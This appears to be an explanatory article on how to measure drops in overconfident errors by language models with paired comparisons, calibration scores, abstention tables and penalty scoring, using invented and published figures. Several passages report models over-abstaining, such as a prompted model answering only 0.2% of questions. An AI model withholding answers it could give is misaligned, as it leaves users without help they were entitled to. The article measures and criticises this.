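# Measuring reductions in overconfident errors by language models with paired comparisons

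## Overconfident errors and the reason for asking the same questions twice

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such programs, and they give some wrong answers in the same assured tone as their right ones. An overconfident error is an answer that sounds certain but is wrong or not supported by the available information. Developers try to make these errors rarer by changing the prompt, the model or the training method. To find out whether a change helped, and how much, researchers usually run a paired comparison, in which they put the same questions to the system with and without the change and analyse the difference question by question.

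### A wrong birthday and a missing weight

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), but his birthday is in autumn. The differing dates show that the model was guessing, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so someone has to check its answers against the truth. As Kimia Hamidieh, a graduate student at MIT, points out in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, getting the same reply repeatedly does not show that it is correct.

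Kalai and colleagues attribute overconfident errors partly to scoring. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can therefore gain points by guessing, with no risk of losing any.

Other questions have no right answer without more information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) describes a dog owner with a prescription for 5 milligrams of the steroid Prednisone per kilogram of body weight, who asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model that replies "100 milligrams" has assumed, without saying so, that the dog weighs 20 kilograms. The reply is an overconfident error even if the dog does weigh that much, because nothing in the question supported the figure. A sound reply asks for the weight or explains how to work out the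 dose from it. The paper calls this abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by admitting uncertainty or pointing out what is missing. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026), models routinely answer questions that the information given cannot settle.

Researchers can create such questions by deleting necessary information. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), for example, removes a single piece of context from a solvable language puzzle, which leaves a nearly identical puzzle without a solution. This method compares two versions of a question, whereas a paired comparison of prompts or models keeps the question the same and changes the system that answers it.

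Studies define overconfident errors differently. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, counts definitive medical advice given on insufficient evidence, whether or not the advice is correct. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) counts an answer only if it is incorrect, high-risk or unsafe, and is also above a set level of confidence. The arithmetic below works with either definition, as long as the same one applies to both conditions.

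### One set of questions, two conditions

The experiment uses N questions and two conditions. The baseline might be a standard prompt, and the intervention the same prompt with an added instruction to say when information is missing. Such an instruction may help, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written one raised abstention in models of 2024 and 2025. The model answers every question once under each condition. A human marker or a judge (a second language model that labels answers against a written rubric) then records a 1 for an overconfident error and a 0 for anything else. The 2N answers give N pairs of results, one pair per question. If the experiment tests several models, each has its own N pairs.

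Comparing the intervention with an older score from a different set of questions would save half the work, but a difference in scores could then come from the questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with school exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second candidate may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. If both take the same exam, the ten-point difference is stronger evidence that the second candidate is better.

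The same thing happens with overconfident errors. Suppose 70 of the 100 baseline questions lack a necessary detail, but only 40 of the 100 intervention questions do. The error rate will probably fall even if the new instruction has no effect. Afrasyab replaced an interim analysis because the two prompts had mostly run on different items.

Splitting one pool of questions at random between the conditions would remove the systematic bias, since neither condition would tend to get the harder half. One condition could still get harder questions by chance, and the difference can be large when the pool is small. Putting every question to both conditions removes this source of chance variation, because whatever makes a question hard is present in both conditions.

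Independent repeat measurements are difficult to take with people. A student who sits the same exam twice remembers the first sitting, and a patient who has had one treatment cannot return to the untreated state before trying the other. Wang notes both obstacles when explaining why scientists can seldom take truly independent repeat measurements outside a computer. Neither applies to a language model, because answering a question does not change its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds. In a new conversation, the model also receives no text from the earlier one. The second answer therefore does not depend on the first, and the order of the two runs should not matter.

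The experimenter has to protect this independence. Some chat products carry notes from one conversation into the next, and this feature has to be turned off. Providers also update their models, sometimes from one week to the next, and an update between the two runs adds a second change to the one being tested.

### The two-by-two table

In each pair, the model can make an overconfident error under both conditions, only at baseline, only under the intervention, or under neither. Here are the counts of each outcome for 20 invented questions.

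| | Intervention: error | Intervention: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline: error** | a = 5 | b = 6 | 11 |
| **Baseline: no error** | c = 1 | d = 8 | 9 |
| **Total** | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The baseline error rate is (a + b)/N, or 11 in 20, which is 55%. The rate under the intervention is (a + c)/N, or 6 in 20, which is 30%. In the subtraction the a's cancel:

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{a+b}{N} - \frac{a+c}{N} = \frac{b-c}{N} = \frac{6-1}{20} = 0.25$$

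The estimated reduction is 25 percentage points. Averaging the paired differences across questions gives the same result. The difference, baseline minus intervention, is +1 for the six questions where only the baseline produced an error, −1 for the one where only the intervention did, and 0 for the other thirteen, so the average over all 20 is 0.25.

Only seven questions moved the estimate up or down. Statisticians call these discordant pairs, meaning that exactly one of the two answers is an error. The model made an error both times on five of the other questions and made none on the remaining eight. These thirteen questions count towards N but give no evidence about which condition is better.

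Even a useless intervention would produce some discordant pairs, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. If someone ran the baseline twice and labelled the second run "intervention", a few questions would switch from error to no error, and about as many would switch back. The evidence for a real effect is how lopsided the split is, which can't be seen from the two rates alone. Rates of 55% and 30% could equally come from eleven discordant pairs in one direction and six in the other, and the 25-point difference would then be much less convincing.

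### Percentage points and relative reductions

A fall from 55% to 30% is a reduction of 25 percentage points. It is also a relative reduction of 45%, because the number of errors fell from 11 to 6, a net fall of 5. Both figures are correct, but readers easily confuse them. In Afrasyab's study, unsafe overconfidence fell from 592 of 1,200 answers (49.3%) to 296 (24.7%), a drop of 24.7 percentage points. The relative reduction, calculated from those counts, is exactly half. This makes the drop in percentage points equal to the remaining rate, so readers could easily mistake one for the other.

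Models can rank differently depending on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or relative to the baseline. A model whose error rate falls from 80% to 50% improves by 30 points, a relative reduction of 37.5%. One whose rate falls from 10% to 4% improves by only 6 points, but that is a relative reduction of 60%. Percentage points show how many answers per hundred changed, which is usually what matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the change, and the average paired difference measures them directly. A relative reduction is unstable when baseline errors are few, because it divides by the baseline rate. For example, going from two errors to one is a 50% reduction.

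### From 20 questions to the questions nobody asked

The 20 test questions matter mainly as a guide to how the system will do on similar questions that users have yet to ask. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this explicit by assuming that the questions in a test are drawn at random from an unseen, infinitely large population. The true reduction is the average over that whole population, and the 25-point reduction on the test is an estimate of it.

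Treating the questions as a sample from a larger population is optional. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty about the wider population is greater, because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. Sometimes the fixed set is the target, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions, but most claims about overconfidence concern the wider population. In practice, test authors write or pick their questions and rarely draw them at random, so the population amounts to "questions like these". Statistical formulas cannot correct for a set of questions that is unlike what users will ask.

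The standard error describes how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the measurement with a fresh draw of N questions. Wang gives the example of two models answering the same 100 true-or-false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other 52. A fresh draw of questions would typically shift a score of 50 by about 5 in either direction, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

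For the 20 invented questions, Miller's formula for paired differences gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Treating the two runs as if they had used unrelated questions would give 15 to 16 points. With eleven discordant pairs in one direction and six in the other, the paired standard error would be about 20 points, although the estimated reduction would still be 25 points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which in the example gives a range from about 1 to about 49 points. If researchers drew new questions many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true reduction. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the true reduction lies inside the one interval they computed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that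 this interpretation applies to a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from an explicit assumption about which values were plausible beforehand.

### Three views of the uncertainty

Researchers agree on the table and on the subtraction. They disagree about the range to put around the result.

Miller argues that a standard error on the question-level differences is enough when there are many questions, with an adjustment if the questions come in related groups. He considers the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Wang similarly considers the standard-error approach sound for tests with more than about 100 questions.

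The 20-question example shows why others want resampling or exact methods. Its interval runs from 1 to 49 points, which just excludes zero and so by the usual convention counts as evidence of a real reduction. But only seven pairs were discordant. If the intervention made no difference, each of those seven would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight, well above the customary threshold of one in twenty. Bowyer and colleagues argue that with fewer than a few hundred questions the standard formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow. They find that the bootstrap does not fix this, and they recommend Bayesian intervals for paired data.

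A third group thinks this argument addresses the smaller part of the problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that adding questions does not reduce the error from the choice of judge or prompt wording, so a large test can give a narrow interval around a figure that another judge would not reproduce. In his analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute up to half of the variance in performance to rewordings that leave a question's meaning intact. On MMLU, however, a multiple-choice benchmark scored with an answer key instead of a judge, Messing traces about 80% of the variance to the questions and under 3% to the prompts. All these shares describe single scores.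 A paired difference cancels any error that adds the same amount to both conditions, so the extra uncertainty in a reduction could be much smaller than the shares suggest, or just as large if the judge or wording affects one condition more than the other.

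## What to count: confident errors, calibration scores and withheld answers

Filling in the two-by-two table requires a rule that scores every answer as 1 or 0, and the rule can determine whether an intervention appears to work. Some studies use a confidence threshold, and others use a rubric for unsupported answers. Many compare the model's confidence with its accuracy over the whole test instead of counting errors. An intervention can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and none of them shows on its own whether the model has simply stopped answering.

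### Ten answers and five measures

In this invented example, a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column records whether the wording is definite, meaning the answer neither admits uncertainty nor asks for missing information.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Enough information in the question? | Definite wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
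| 1 | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.95 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.95 | no | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.85 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.85 | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | 0.75 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0.75 | no | no | yes |
| 9 | 0.65 | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | 0.55 | no | no | no |

The simplest measure is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly with a confidence at or above some threshold τ. Writing c for the confidence, and y for correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), the rate is

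$$E_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i = 0 \text{ and } c_i \ge \tau\,]$$

where the bold 1 stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.8, answers 4 and 6 count, so the rate is 20%. The case for this measure is that it counts the event people worry about, a wrong answer that someone might act on because the system seemed sure. An answer key settles whether the answer was wrong, nobody has to judge its tone, and every question gets a 1 or a 0, so the paired arithmetic works unchanged.

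Counting confident errors requires a number for the confidence, which depends on whether researchers ask the model to state one or use the probability it assigns to its chosen option. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, collected both for several models on medical exam questions. When the correct option was missing from the list, Mistral-7B, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 0.998, while the average probability of its chosen options was 0.657. With a threshold of 0.8, nearly every error would count as confident under the stated figures, but probably far fewer would under the probabilities.

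A rubric label needs no number. The marker reads the answer and decides whether it is definite (d = 1) although the question did not contain sufficient information (s = 0):

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,d_i = 1 \text{ and } s_i = 0\,]$$

Answers 3, 4 and 8 meet this description, so the rate is 30%. Only answer 4 is also a confident error by the threshold rule. Answer 3 happens to be correct but is unsupported. Answer 8 has a stated confidence of only 0.75, but it would seem certain to a reader who saw only the sentence. The argument for a rubric is that people mostly read sentences. A rubric also works for long free-text answers, and for questions that have no correct answer until someone supplies more information. But this rubric gives answer 6 a 0, even though the answer is wrong, because the question contained everything the model needed.

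The wording of a rubric needs as much care as a threshold. In the introduction to his clinical study, Afrasyab counts unsupported advice as unsafe only if it neither states uncertainty nor requests the missing information. His methods section joins the two conditions with "or", so a reply that admits uncertainty but doesn't ask for the missing test result could be safe under the first definition and unsafe under the second. Markers can also misapply a clear rubric.

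Calibration error takes the stated confidences at face value and checks them against results. If a model says 0.8 on a hundred occasions, about eighty of those answers should be correct. The usual version, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bin:

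$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

With bins 0.1 wide, the top bin holds four answers with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.20. The gaps in the other bins are 0.35, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.55. The calibration error is the weighted average of all five gaps, 0.29. It doesn't require choosing a confidence threshold, and it shows whether a user can take "90% sure" to mean a 90% chance of being right.

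The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.27, and lower is better. Its main advantage is that it rewards honest statements of confidence. If an answer has a true chance q of being correct and the model's stated confidence is c, the expected score is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when c equals q and rises when confidence is overstated or understated.

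AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, describe it as a test of how well a confidence score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It can be calculated by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one and finding how often the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

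$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs. The correct answer ranks higher in 13 of them and ties in 5. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 15.5/24, or about 0.65. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. A hospital whose doctors can check only a fifth of a system's answers would care about this figure most, because it needs to know which fifth to check.

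Confident errors, rubric labels and the Brier score give a value for each question, so researchers can calculate the paired difference between baseline and intervention on each one. Calibration error and AUROC can be calculated only over a set of answers. Researchers can still compare them across conditions, but must estimate the standard error another way, usually with the bootstrap.

### Lower confidence and better judgement are different things

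An intervention might leave all ten answers unchanged and only lower the model's stated confidence in each. The table shows the effect of lowering every confidence by 0.2, lowering every confidence by 0.5, and setting every confidence to 0.6.

| Stated confidence | Errors at 0.8 or above | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 20% | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Every figure lowered by 0.2 | 0% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
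| Every figure lowered by 0.5 | 0% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

All three changes eliminate confident errors, because no answer is left above 0.8. Lowering each confidence by 0.2 brings the average from 0.82 to 0.62, which is closer to the model's accuracy of 60%. Lowering each by 0.5 makes the model underconfident, with the same calibration error as at baseline and a worse Brier score. Neither change makes the confidences better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Giving 0.6 for every answer reduces the calibration error to zero but provides no information about which answers to trust. If the wording of the answers doesn't change, the rubric rate stays at 30% in all three cases.

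Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams under four prompts. The baseline prompt contained no warning. The strongest warning was that the information might not be enough to diagnose with certainty and that the model should answer cautiously if unsure. The clinical details and correct answers stayed the same, so the experiment tested the effect of the warning alone.

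For GPT-4o-mini, the strongest warning reduced confident errors (at a threshold of 0.8) by about a third, from 24.8% to 16.2% of questions. Calibration error fell only slightly, from 0.193 to 0.176, and accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.2%. The model made slightly more mistakes but stated a lower confidence for many of them. Wrong answers rose from 147 to 159, while confident errors fell from 124 to 81, so wrong answers below the threshold rose from 23 to 78. Average confidence fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, which would fit many answers moving from just above the threshold to just below it.

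The paper concludes that warnings in the prompt do not meaningfully improve the models' behaviour. That seems fair for GPT-4o-mini but a little harsh for the larger GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, confident errors fell from 18.0% to 13.0%, accuracy rose by two points, and calibration error fell from 0.119 to 0.079. The choice of measure matters much less when all the measures move the same way.

The choice can also reverse the ranking of two models. In another experiment on the same questions, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so that picking anything else was a mistake. GPT-4o did much better on total errors, picking a wrong option on 61.8% of questions against 80.8% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 stated lower confidences, and only 18.6% of its answers were errors with confidence above the threshold, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. Which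 model is safer depends on whether the user sees the stated confidence and pays attention to it.

### Choosing a threshold after seeing the results

The threshold of 0.8 is a convention, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it to 0.7 or 0.9. Because researchers can choose the threshold, they can find a reduction that isn't there, possibly without meaning to.

The four wrong answers among the ten have confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55. If the same four are still wrong under an intervention, but with confidences of 0.85, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.75, the change in confident errors depends on the threshold. They fall from one to none at a threshold of 0.9, stay at two at 0.8, and rise from three to four at 0.7. A researcher who looks at all three results and reports only the first has created the reduction by choosing the threshold. Fixing the threshold before the run prevents this, and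 reporting the counts at several thresholds lets readers see whether the result depends on the choice of threshold.

A threshold can affect a result even when it isn't part of the reported outcome. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce overconfident errors by switching off some of a model's attention heads, the components that control which parts of the text the model draws on at each step. They sorted a small sample of answers, typically fewer than 50, into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the model's confidence was above or below 0.5. For each group, they trained an adjustable gate on every head to estimate which heads contributed to that kind of answer. They then listed the heads that supported confident wrong answers, added those that did not support confident right ones, and switched off the six to eight most influential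 heads for every test question, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, this gave LLaMA-3.1-8B a calibration error of 0.049. Temperature scaling, a standard method that rescales a model's probabilities without changing its chosen answers, gave 0.057. Accuracy was about the same, at 61% and 60%. Ren and colleagues also report MMLU results for five other thresholds for sorting the answers. Four of them give a calibration error between 0.064 and 0.071, worse than temperature scaling, so the advantage on this measure depends heavily on using a threshold of 0.5. The Brier score is less sensitive to the threshold and stays below that of temperature scaling at all six.

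The study aims to reduce overconfident errors, which it defines as wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.5. But its main results are accuracy, calibration error, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood, none of which counts these errors. Calibration error could fall because the model became less confident in its wrong answers, or because it became more appropriately confident in its right ones. A low calibration error also doesn't mean that the model is accurate. In one of the paper's control experiments, switching off a different set of heads cut accuracy to 43%, but calibration error was still only 0.069 because the model's confidence had fallen too.

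### When the model stops answering

A system that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no confident errors and gives no unsupported definite answers, so a study that measured only these outcomes would record a complete success. Afrasyab acknowledges that his main outcome counts abstaining on an answerable question as safe, so it cannot detect excessive abstention. He measured diagnoses separately and found that correct ones became much less common.

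Even an ordinary prompt can lead a model to a low error rate by making it withhold nearly every answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain and asked them questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered 0.2% of the questions and got 12% of those wrong, the lowest error rate of any method tested on that model. Without the instruction, it answered 96% of the questions and got 68% of those wrong.

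Dividing by the number of answered questions, as in that 12% figure, also means the comparison is no longer paired, because the baseline and intervention error rates come from different sets of questions. The questions a model still answers under a cautious prompt are probably the easier ones, which brings back the bias that asking the same questions twice was meant to remove.

A three-by-three table keeps every question in the comparison. The one below uses invented results for 100 answerable questions and assumes that the model states every wrong answer confidently. If some wrong answers were hedged, they would need their own row and column.

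| | After: correct | After: confident error | After: abstained | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: correct** | 34 | 2 | 24 | 60 |
| **Before: confident error** | 3 | 9 | 18 | 30 |
| **Before: abstained** | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total after** | 38 | 12 | 50 | 100 |

Confident errors fell from 30 to 12, a reduction of 18 percentage points. With the intervention, the model corrected only 3 of its original errors and abstained on 18 others (middle row). It also made 3 new errors, 2 on questions it had previously answered correctly and 1 on a question it had declined (middle column). It lost 26 correct answers, 24 of them by abstaining (top row), and gained 4 on other questions, for a net loss of 22.

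The error rate among answered questions exaggerates how much more reliable the model became. Before the intervention, the model answered 90 questions and got 30 wrong, or 33%. Afterwards it answered 50 and got 12 wrong, or 24%. Most of this nine-point drop came from a change in which questions the model answered, since its errors on the 48 questions it answered both times fell only from 12 to 11. Restricting the analysis to those 48 would restore the pairing, but it would leave out every question on which the model withheld an answer, and those questions account for most of the intervention's effect.

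The table also assumes that each question has an answer the model could reasonably give. When a question lacks necessary information, counting an abstention as a lost answer would be a mistake. Wen and colleagues separate the two cases in their survey and describe an over-conservativeness score, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. In this example, the score rises from 10% to 50%. A test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions needs a separate table for each kind.

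### Adding "I don't know" to the options

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in most of such a table with real results. The researchers tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion weights (far fewer than the largest systems have) on four multiple-choice benchmarks, using 100 questions for each combination of model and benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, first choosing from four options and then from the same options with "I don't know" inserted at a random position. If the model chose the same answer again, the researchers kept it. If it chose anything else, they recorded an abstention.

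The models themselves rarely chose "I don't know". Across the paper's 1,600 question pairs, its counts add up to 32 cases where they did and another 439 where they switched to a different substantive answer. Readers can use these counts and the paper's error rates to compare the researchers' method with simply accepting the second answer.

| Outcome of the 1,600 questions | Accept the second answer | Withhold any answer that changed |
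|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 153 | 0 |
| Errors withheld | 21 | 322 |
| Correct answers turned into errors | 138 | 0 |
| Correct answers withheld | 11 | 149 |
| **Errors remaining (644 before)** | 608 | 322 |
| **Correct answers remaining (956 before)** | 960 | 807 |

Accepting the second answer reduces errors by only 36 and adds only 4 correct answers. The models corrected 153 errors but introduced 138 new ones. Withholding the changed answers halves the errors, from 644 to 322, but loses 149 correct answers. This method can't correct any errors, because every changed answer becomes an abstention.

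The error rate alone does not count those 149 lost answers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal therefore also report what they call composite risk, the share of questions that the model either answers wrongly or abstains from unnecessarily. This falls from 40.3% to 29.4%, a much smaller improvement than the halving of errors. The improvement also varies a great deal. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's errors fall from 68 to 32 and its correct answers from 32 to 22. On the much easier CommonsenseQA, the method withholds three of Qwen's errors and three of its correct answers, so the composite risk does not change.

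These figures don't show how many of the withheld errors were confident, because the models chose a letter and the main outcomes treat every wrong letter alike. The models may well have been unsure of the answers that changed when the list gained an option. If so, the method would remove mostly unconfident errors and leave the confident ones. It is also unclear why the answers changed. Inserting a new option moves some of the old ones, which could itself change answers, and the comparison methods did not include a second run with the options reordered and no "I don't know".

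### A limit on lost answers

One way to deal with the abstention problem is to set a limit, before running the test, on how many correct answers the intervention may lose. To pass, the intervention must reduce confident errors and keep the loss of correct answers within that limit. Drug trials use the same idea to check that a gentler treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard one.

If the limit is a loss of five percentage points, the invented intervention clearly fails because it loses 22. Withholding changed answers in the small-model study would also fail, since it loses 149 of 1,600, or 9.3 points. It might fail even a ten-point limit, because the estimated loss is uncertain and a strict test requires the whole confidence interval for the loss to lie within the limit. A small test often can't show this even when the true loss is modest.

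Researchers have to set the limit before they see the results, for the same reason as the threshold. A researcher who already knows that the loss is 9.3 points can easily find reasons why ten would be acceptable. Choosing the limit in advance still takes judgement, and the right figure for a medical triage line will differ from that for a trivia app. With a fixed limit, nobody has to decide how many lost answers one avoided error is worth. But under a five-point limit, a loss of 4.9 points is acceptable and a loss of 5.1 is a failure, however many errors the intervention prevented.

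### A penalty for wrong answers

The alternative is to put everything into one score. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a deduction for a wrong answer that depends on a confidence target t:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The formula makes answering worthwhile exactly when the model's chance of being right is above the target. If that chance is p, the expected score from answering is

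$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive when p is greater than t and negative when it is smaller. Ordinary benchmark scoring corresponds to a target of 0.

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the target and the penalty, much as some school exams tell students how many marks they lose for a wrong answer. They argue that without a stated target no single model can be best, because one developer will build a cautious model and another a bold one, and each will score best under some penalty. In a paired comparison, the statement has to appear in both conditions, because a penalty mentioned only in the intervention prompt is part of the intervention.

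Each question gets a score under each condition, so the comparison stays paired. Here it makes sense to subtract the baseline score from the intervention score, since a higher score is better. An error that becomes an abstention gains the penalty, and a correct answer that becomes an abstention loses 1 point. Adding up all 100 questions in the three-by-three table simplifies to

$$\text{change in total score} = \text{penalty} \times \text{fall in errors} - \text{fall in correct answers}$$

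With a penalty of 1, the intervention lowers the total from 60 − 30 = 30 to 38 − 12 = 26, or by 0.04 points per question. With a penalty of 3, it raises the total from 60 − 90 = −30 to 38 − 36 = 2, or by 0.32 points per question. Because the intervention loses 22 correct answers and avoids 18 wrong ones, it breaks even at a penalty of 22/18, or about 1.2, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.55. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more damage than that.

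Some existing measures implicitly use a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The survey by Wen and colleagues includes effective reliability, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. The fall in composite risk in the small-model study is equivalent to a gain in this score. Errors fell by 322 and correct answers by 149, so the score at a penalty of 1 rises by 173 points over 1,600 questions, or 0.108 per question, which matches the 10.8-percentage-point fall in composite risk. At a penalty of 3, the gain is 0.51 per question.

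Penalty scoring doesn't distinguish confident errors from hedged ones. If the answer is wrong, "1912" and "probably 1912, but I'm not sure" get the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept this simplification, and note that hedging, leaving out details and asking questions are all ways of expressing uncertainty that a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't capture. To reward hedging, a study would also have to report confident errors, or give hedged errors a smaller penalty.

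### Checking what the model withheld

To help distinguish careful abstention from general reluctance, Zong and colleagues asked a model again whenever it abstained and required its best guess. They could then calculate the share of eventual errors that the model had withheld, and the share of eventual correct answers that it had given straight away. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a score that is 0 both for a model that always answers and for one that never does. Llama-3-8B, which answered 0.2% of questions when told it could say "I don't know", withheld nearly all of its errors but scored 0.006.

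Their own intervention is a prompt that combines a request for a confidence figure, a scoring rule (1 point for a correct answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining) and five norms, among them telling the truth, not making assumptions without evidence and taking responsibility for one's words. The researchers isolated the effect of the norms by comparing the full prompt with a version without them. With the norms, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions instead of 68%, and the error rate among its answers fell from 42% to 36%. The abstention score rose from 0.38 to 0.44, so the extra abstentions were disproportionately on questions that the model would have got wrong.

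The 36% and 42% come from different sets of answered questions, but multiplying each by the share answered gives a rate over all questions. The norms reduced wrong answers from about 29% to 20% of all questions and correct answers from about 39% to 36%. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is above roughly 0.4. The error rate doesn't account for confidence, so a wrong answer that the model labels 0.3 counts as much as one it labels 0.95. For this model, a simpler method did slightly better: ranking answers by stated confidence and showing only the top 56% gave an error rate of 32%. However, the full prompt had lower calibration error and did better than the ranking method on the other two models in the main comparison.

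The results raise doubt about whether announcing penalties changes how models behave. With 1 point for a correct answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, a model maximising its score would answer only when its chance of being right was above 70%. GPT-5 mini was right in only about 64% of the answers it gave. Zong and colleagues also found that its behaviour depended far more on the size of the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for being wrong, although a heavy enough penalty should make any score-maximising test-taker very cautious. The penalty formula is still a sound way to mark answers, but models may not adjust their answers to it as a student would.

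## The case for a standard error on question-level differences

Miller and Wang apply textbook statistics to the paired differences. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of N. By the central limit theorem, with enough questions the average would approximately follow a bell curve over repeated samples, even though a single difference can take only three values. This justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. Both papers deal mainly with accuracy, but the same arithmetic works for overconfident errors.

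### What pairing subtracts

Let A be the baseline result on a question and B the result under the intervention, each 1 for an overconfident error and 0 otherwise, with averages p_A and p_B. The variance of A − B is the average squared distance of A − B from its own mean. That distance is (A − p_A) − (B − p_B), and multiplying out its square gives three terms:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

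The covariance is the average of (A − p_A)(B − p_B). It is positive when the questions that cause errors at baseline also tend to cause them under the intervention. Results from two unrelated sets of questions have no covariance, so the unpaired formula omits the covariance term that the paired formula subtracts.

With 1s and 0s, everything needed is in the two-by-two table. The squared difference is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other, which gives

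$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \frac{b+c}{N} - \left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2 \qquad \text{Cov}(A,B) = \frac{a}{N} - p_A\,p_B$$

The covariance is therefore the share of questions with an error both times, minus the share expected if the two sets of errors were independent.

Afrasyab reports 1,200 pairs. In 348 of them only the baseline answer was unsafely overconfident, and in 52 only the intervention answer was. Since the baseline produced 592 such answers in all, 244 pairs had one under both prompts. The paper publishes these counts, while the calculation that follows is new:

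$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \frac{400}{1200} - \left(\frac{296}{1200}\right)^2 = 0.272 \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.272}{1200}} = 0.0151$$

The reduction is 24.7 percentage points, with an interval of 21.7 to 27.6. Afrasyab's own interval, from 10,000 bootstrap resamples, is 21.8 to 27.7. The agreement supports Miller's view that a simple average over many questions doesn't need a bootstrap.

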